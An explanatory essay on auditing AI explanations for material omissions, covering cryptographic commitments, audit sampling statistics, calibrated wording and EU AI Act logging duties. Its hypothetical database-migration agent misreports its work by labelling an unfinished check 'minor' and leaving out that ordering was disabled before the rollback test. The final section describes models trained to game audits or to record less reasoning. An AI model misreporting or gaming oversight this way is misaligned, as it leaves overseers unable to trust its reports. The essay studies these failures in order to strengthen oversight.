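An auditor can't measure what an explanation omits if the company can trim the full record to match. A *cryptographic commitment* prevents this. It is a short code that ties the company to one version of a file without revealing the contents:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

Here $m$ is the full record, $r$ is a long random number, and $\|$ means joining the two. $H$ is a hash function, a standard program that turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one character of the record gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find another record that gives the same one. The random number stops an outsider from testing guesses about the record's contents against the code.

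The order of events matters:

1. When the AI system finishes its work, logging software computes $c$ and sends it to the auditor.
2. The system, or a separate summariser, writes the explanation and the loss report.
3. The auditor chooses which cases to check, using random numbers that the company can't predict.
4. The company hands over $m$ and $r$ for those cases, and the auditor recomputes the code. If it matches, nobody has changed the record since step 1.

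A company that says it has lost a chosen record should fail that check, since otherwise it could hide embarrassing records by saying they were lost. The encrypted reasoning that Anthropic sends to developers lacks step 4, because only Anthropic can decrypt it.

A commitment does not prove that the record was complete when the software sealed it. The auditor needs a second source for that, such as a log kept by the customer's own servers.

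How long to keep the record depends on how long faults in the recorded decision take to emerge. Six months may be enough for a software change that fails within days, but loan refusals need longer because discrimination may be visible only across many applicants. Text takes little space, about 80 kilobytes for 20,000 tokens of reasoning. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, stored at two bytes per number, the activations take up 1.3 megabytes per token, or about 26 gigabytes for the same reasoning. Instead of storing activations, a provider could seal the text and the exact model version, then recompute the activations for the auditor, allowing for small rounding differences.

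### What 300 clean checks show

Suppose a share $p$ of a system's explanations have a material omission. If an auditor checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding no material omission is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this is $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. So if the true rate were 1% or higher, a clean audit would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly $3/n$, except when $n$ is very small.

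| Random checks, all clean | Upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One material omission among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The auditor has to fix the number of checks in advance, because a company that could discard a bad audit and start again would eventually get a clean one.

A rate just under 1% could mean almost 100 material omissions in 10,000 explanations, and they might all be in the most dangerous cases. If 2% of an agent's recommendations are irreversible, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. Finding no material omissions in those six can't rule out a rate of 39% among irreversible recommendations, so they need their own sample. The result applies only to the system the auditor tested, so a new model version needs a new audit.

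The calculation depends above all on the auditor recognising a material omission on seeing one. If the auditor recognises a share $s$ of them, the limit becomes

$$p < \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

After 300 clean checks, an auditor who recognises 80% of important omissions can support a limit of 1.25%, while one who recognises 30% can support only 3.3%. To estimate the recognition rate $s$, someone could remove an important fact from each of 50 explanations and mix them in with the others the auditor checks. If the auditor found 40 of them, that would suggest a rate of 80%.

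But people can plant only the kinds of omission they already know about. The clinicians who compared medical notes with transcripts knew what a missing symptom looked like, but an auditor reading activations has no comparable training. The reasoning trace also won't contain anything the model worked out without writing it down. For omissions of that kind, $s$ may be close to zero, and 300 clean checks would then be almost no evidence.

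### An agent recommends a database migration

Imagine that a furniture retailer asks an AI agent whether to move its orders database to a new system. The agent runs 46 checks on a trial copy and writes:

> I recommend moving the orders database on Saturday night. All 40 tables copied correctly in a trial, and a trial switch back to the old system worked. Some minor checks are not described here.

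The agent attaches a loss report, and an auditor later compares it with the log.

| Field | The agent's entry | The auditor's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deciding whether to migrate on Saturday night | Not enough for planning how to recover once customers are using the new system |
| Full record | Log of 640 actions, sealed on Tuesday at 14:05; the AI provider holds the reasoning trace | The seal matches, and the retailer's own server recorded the same commands; the auditor could not open the trace |
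| Compressor | The agent | None |
| Categories left out | Some minor checks, for brevity | 42 checks: 41 passed, and a comparison of the refund records timed out |
| Poorly fitting terms | None | "Copied correctly" means that every table had the right number of rows; the contents matched in 39 tables, and nobody knows about the refunds |
| Fidelity measure | Every claim links to a log entry | The links can't reveal an entry that no claim mentions |
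| Most consequential omission | None known | The agent turned off ordering before the trial switch back; in real use, switching back would lose every order placed since the move |

The auditor first reads only the explanation and writes down a decision, in this case to approve the move. The auditor then reads the log and decides again. If the decision changes, the omission was material by definition. The auditor must know enough about the retailer's business to decide as its manager would.

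The vague flag is fairly easy to catch. "Some minor checks, for brevity" would fit a report on any migration, so the auditor asks for the list of 42 checks and their results, which includes the unfinished refund comparison. The agent gave no sign in its report that this check differed from the rest, but a manager who knew it was unfinished would have wanted it repeated before Saturday.

Finding the missing flag takes more skill, because no entry mentions the problem and the statement that the switch back worked is true. The auditor has to look up the conditions of each successful test and notice that this one began with a command to stop taking orders. If the retailer found a fault on Monday morning and switched back, it would lose all of Sunday's orders. Someone unfamiliar with databases could read that command and see nothing wrong.

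After the audit, the retailer repeats the refund comparison and arranges for the new system to copy each order back to the old one for a week, so it can then migrate safely.

A random audit would probably not have saved this retailer. If auditors check one recommendation in 20, there is a 95% chance that they skip this one, and the agent would have to make 6,000 recommendations for them to check 300. Random audits measure how often the agent's reports fail, but a company about to risk its live orders should have an engineer read the log whatever that rate is.

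### Calibrated language in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also has to condense a lot of evidence into a few sentences for people who won't read the rest. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how IPCC authors should express uncertainty. They can state their confidence in a finding, from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how well it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they can use words with fixed meanings. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "unlikely" at most 33%.

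Authors must also give a *traceable account*, a description in the chapter of the evidence and agreement behind a key finding. It can include their standards of evidence and their assumptions. A reader who doubts a "high confidence" finding can then see how the authors reached it.

Loss reports could adopt fixed meanings too. "Minor" might mean that auditors changed their decision in fewer than 1% of cases after seeing omissions with that label. The retailer's agent could then not have called an unfinished check minor without a record like this to support the label. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know. A loss report likewise needs to distinguish "looked and found nothing" from "did not look", since the agent's "none known" could mean either.

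Fixed vocabularies have problems too. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that report authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. If trained scientists with written guidance use the words inconsistently, AI companies probably will too, so an auditor would have to check the labels as well as the omissions.

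Much of the evidence behind a traceable account is in published studies, which other scientists can read for themselves. Most AI explanations lack this advantage.

### What AI developers must document in late 2026

Developers commonly release a *system card* with a new model, describing the model's tests and their results. They can acknowledge limits in it, as Anthropic did in the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a system card covers the model as a whole, so the retailer couldn't use one to find out what the agent had left out on Tuesday.

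The closest official counterpart to a loss report is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way for providers to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. Its signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report covers test results, the uncertainties and assumptions behind the risk assessment, and the limitations of safety measures. Signatories keep their documentation for at least 10 years after releasing the model, and publish a summary with sensitive material removed if this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

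The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five clean samples can't rule out a fault that affects 45% of cases, so they are more useful as illustrations than as an audit. The AI Office can ask for more, and 300 would be a reasonable request. Outside evaluators should get adequate access to the model, which may include its activations and reasoning traces, and the code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A provider can go without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

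The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring.

| Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs | Six months |
| Keep technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market |

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* contains the logging requirement, and its *Article 18* contains the rule on documentation. activeMind.legal reproduces the article that sets the six-month period. None of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for many systems, including those used for credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Credit systems on the market by the December 2027 date will generally be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

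The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For other systems, the article doesn't explicitly require logs to include the reasoning or material behind an explanation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a full log of system events is inadequate when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what. The retailer's log, for example, would not show whether a manager had read the explanation before approving the move.

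According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

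*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders. Its signatories complain that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers don't have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions in their own right. The code does direct its signatories to track key decisions and justify some of their methods, but they provide that material to the AI Office on request, so the public may never see it.

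Together, these rules cover several fields of the loss report for a model as a whole. They do not require anyone to state the most consequential omission in a particular explanation.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

At $50 a check, an audit of 300 explanations costs $15,000. If each check takes an engineer two hours at $100 an hour, the audit costs $60,000. The sample size hardly depends on how many explanations the system produces, so a bank that makes a million decisions would pay a few cents per decision. A small firm whose agent makes 400 recommendations a year would have to check most of them. It would do better to rely on an audit that the provider arranges across many customers, if those customers use the agent in similar ways. Low-stakes explanations could share one standing report for the method, and only serious decisions would need all seven fields filled in again.

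Finding enough auditors may be harder than paying them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and recruit faster.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because a full record may contain customers' names, debts or medical details, and keeping it longer gives thieves more time to steal it. A variation on the commitment reduces this exposure. The software computes a code for each log entry, using a separate random number for each, then combines the codes in pairs until one remains. An auditor can then confirm a single entry out of 640 using only about ten other codes, without seeing any other entry. This works for follow-up questions but can't replace reading the whole log, because an auditor who sees only selected entries can't find what the company left out. When the retention period ends, the company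 can delete the record and the random numbers, and no one can learn anything useful about any person from the remaining codes.

Companies can protect trade secrets without refusing an audit. The EU code already requires outside evaluators to agree to protect commercially confidential information, and an authority or court could review disputed material privately, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It is harder to decide who should choose and pay the auditor. The European Commission's chapter defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the provider, so an auditor that relies on one AI company for most of its income would not qualify. A regulator or a group of large customers could appoint the auditor instead.

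Boilerplate will appear in loss reports, as it did in Vaughn indexes, and auditors can apply the same swap test. An entry that would fit 200 different migrations just as well should count as a missing flag. This gives the company a reason to write specific entries, but only if customers see the audit results.

The hardest problem is that developers may train models to pass the audit. A model rewarded for clean reports could learn which omissions auditors overlook, so its measured omission rate would fall without its explanations improving. Developers could train on one set of audits and test on another with different auditors and questions. This would help catch omissions that only the first group of auditors overlooks, but not those that every auditor overlooks.

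Training could also change the full record, since a model might score better by writing down less of its reasoning. Auditors should compare trace lengths on similar tasks before and after training, and should not treat a lower omission rate as an improvement if the traces have become much shorter.
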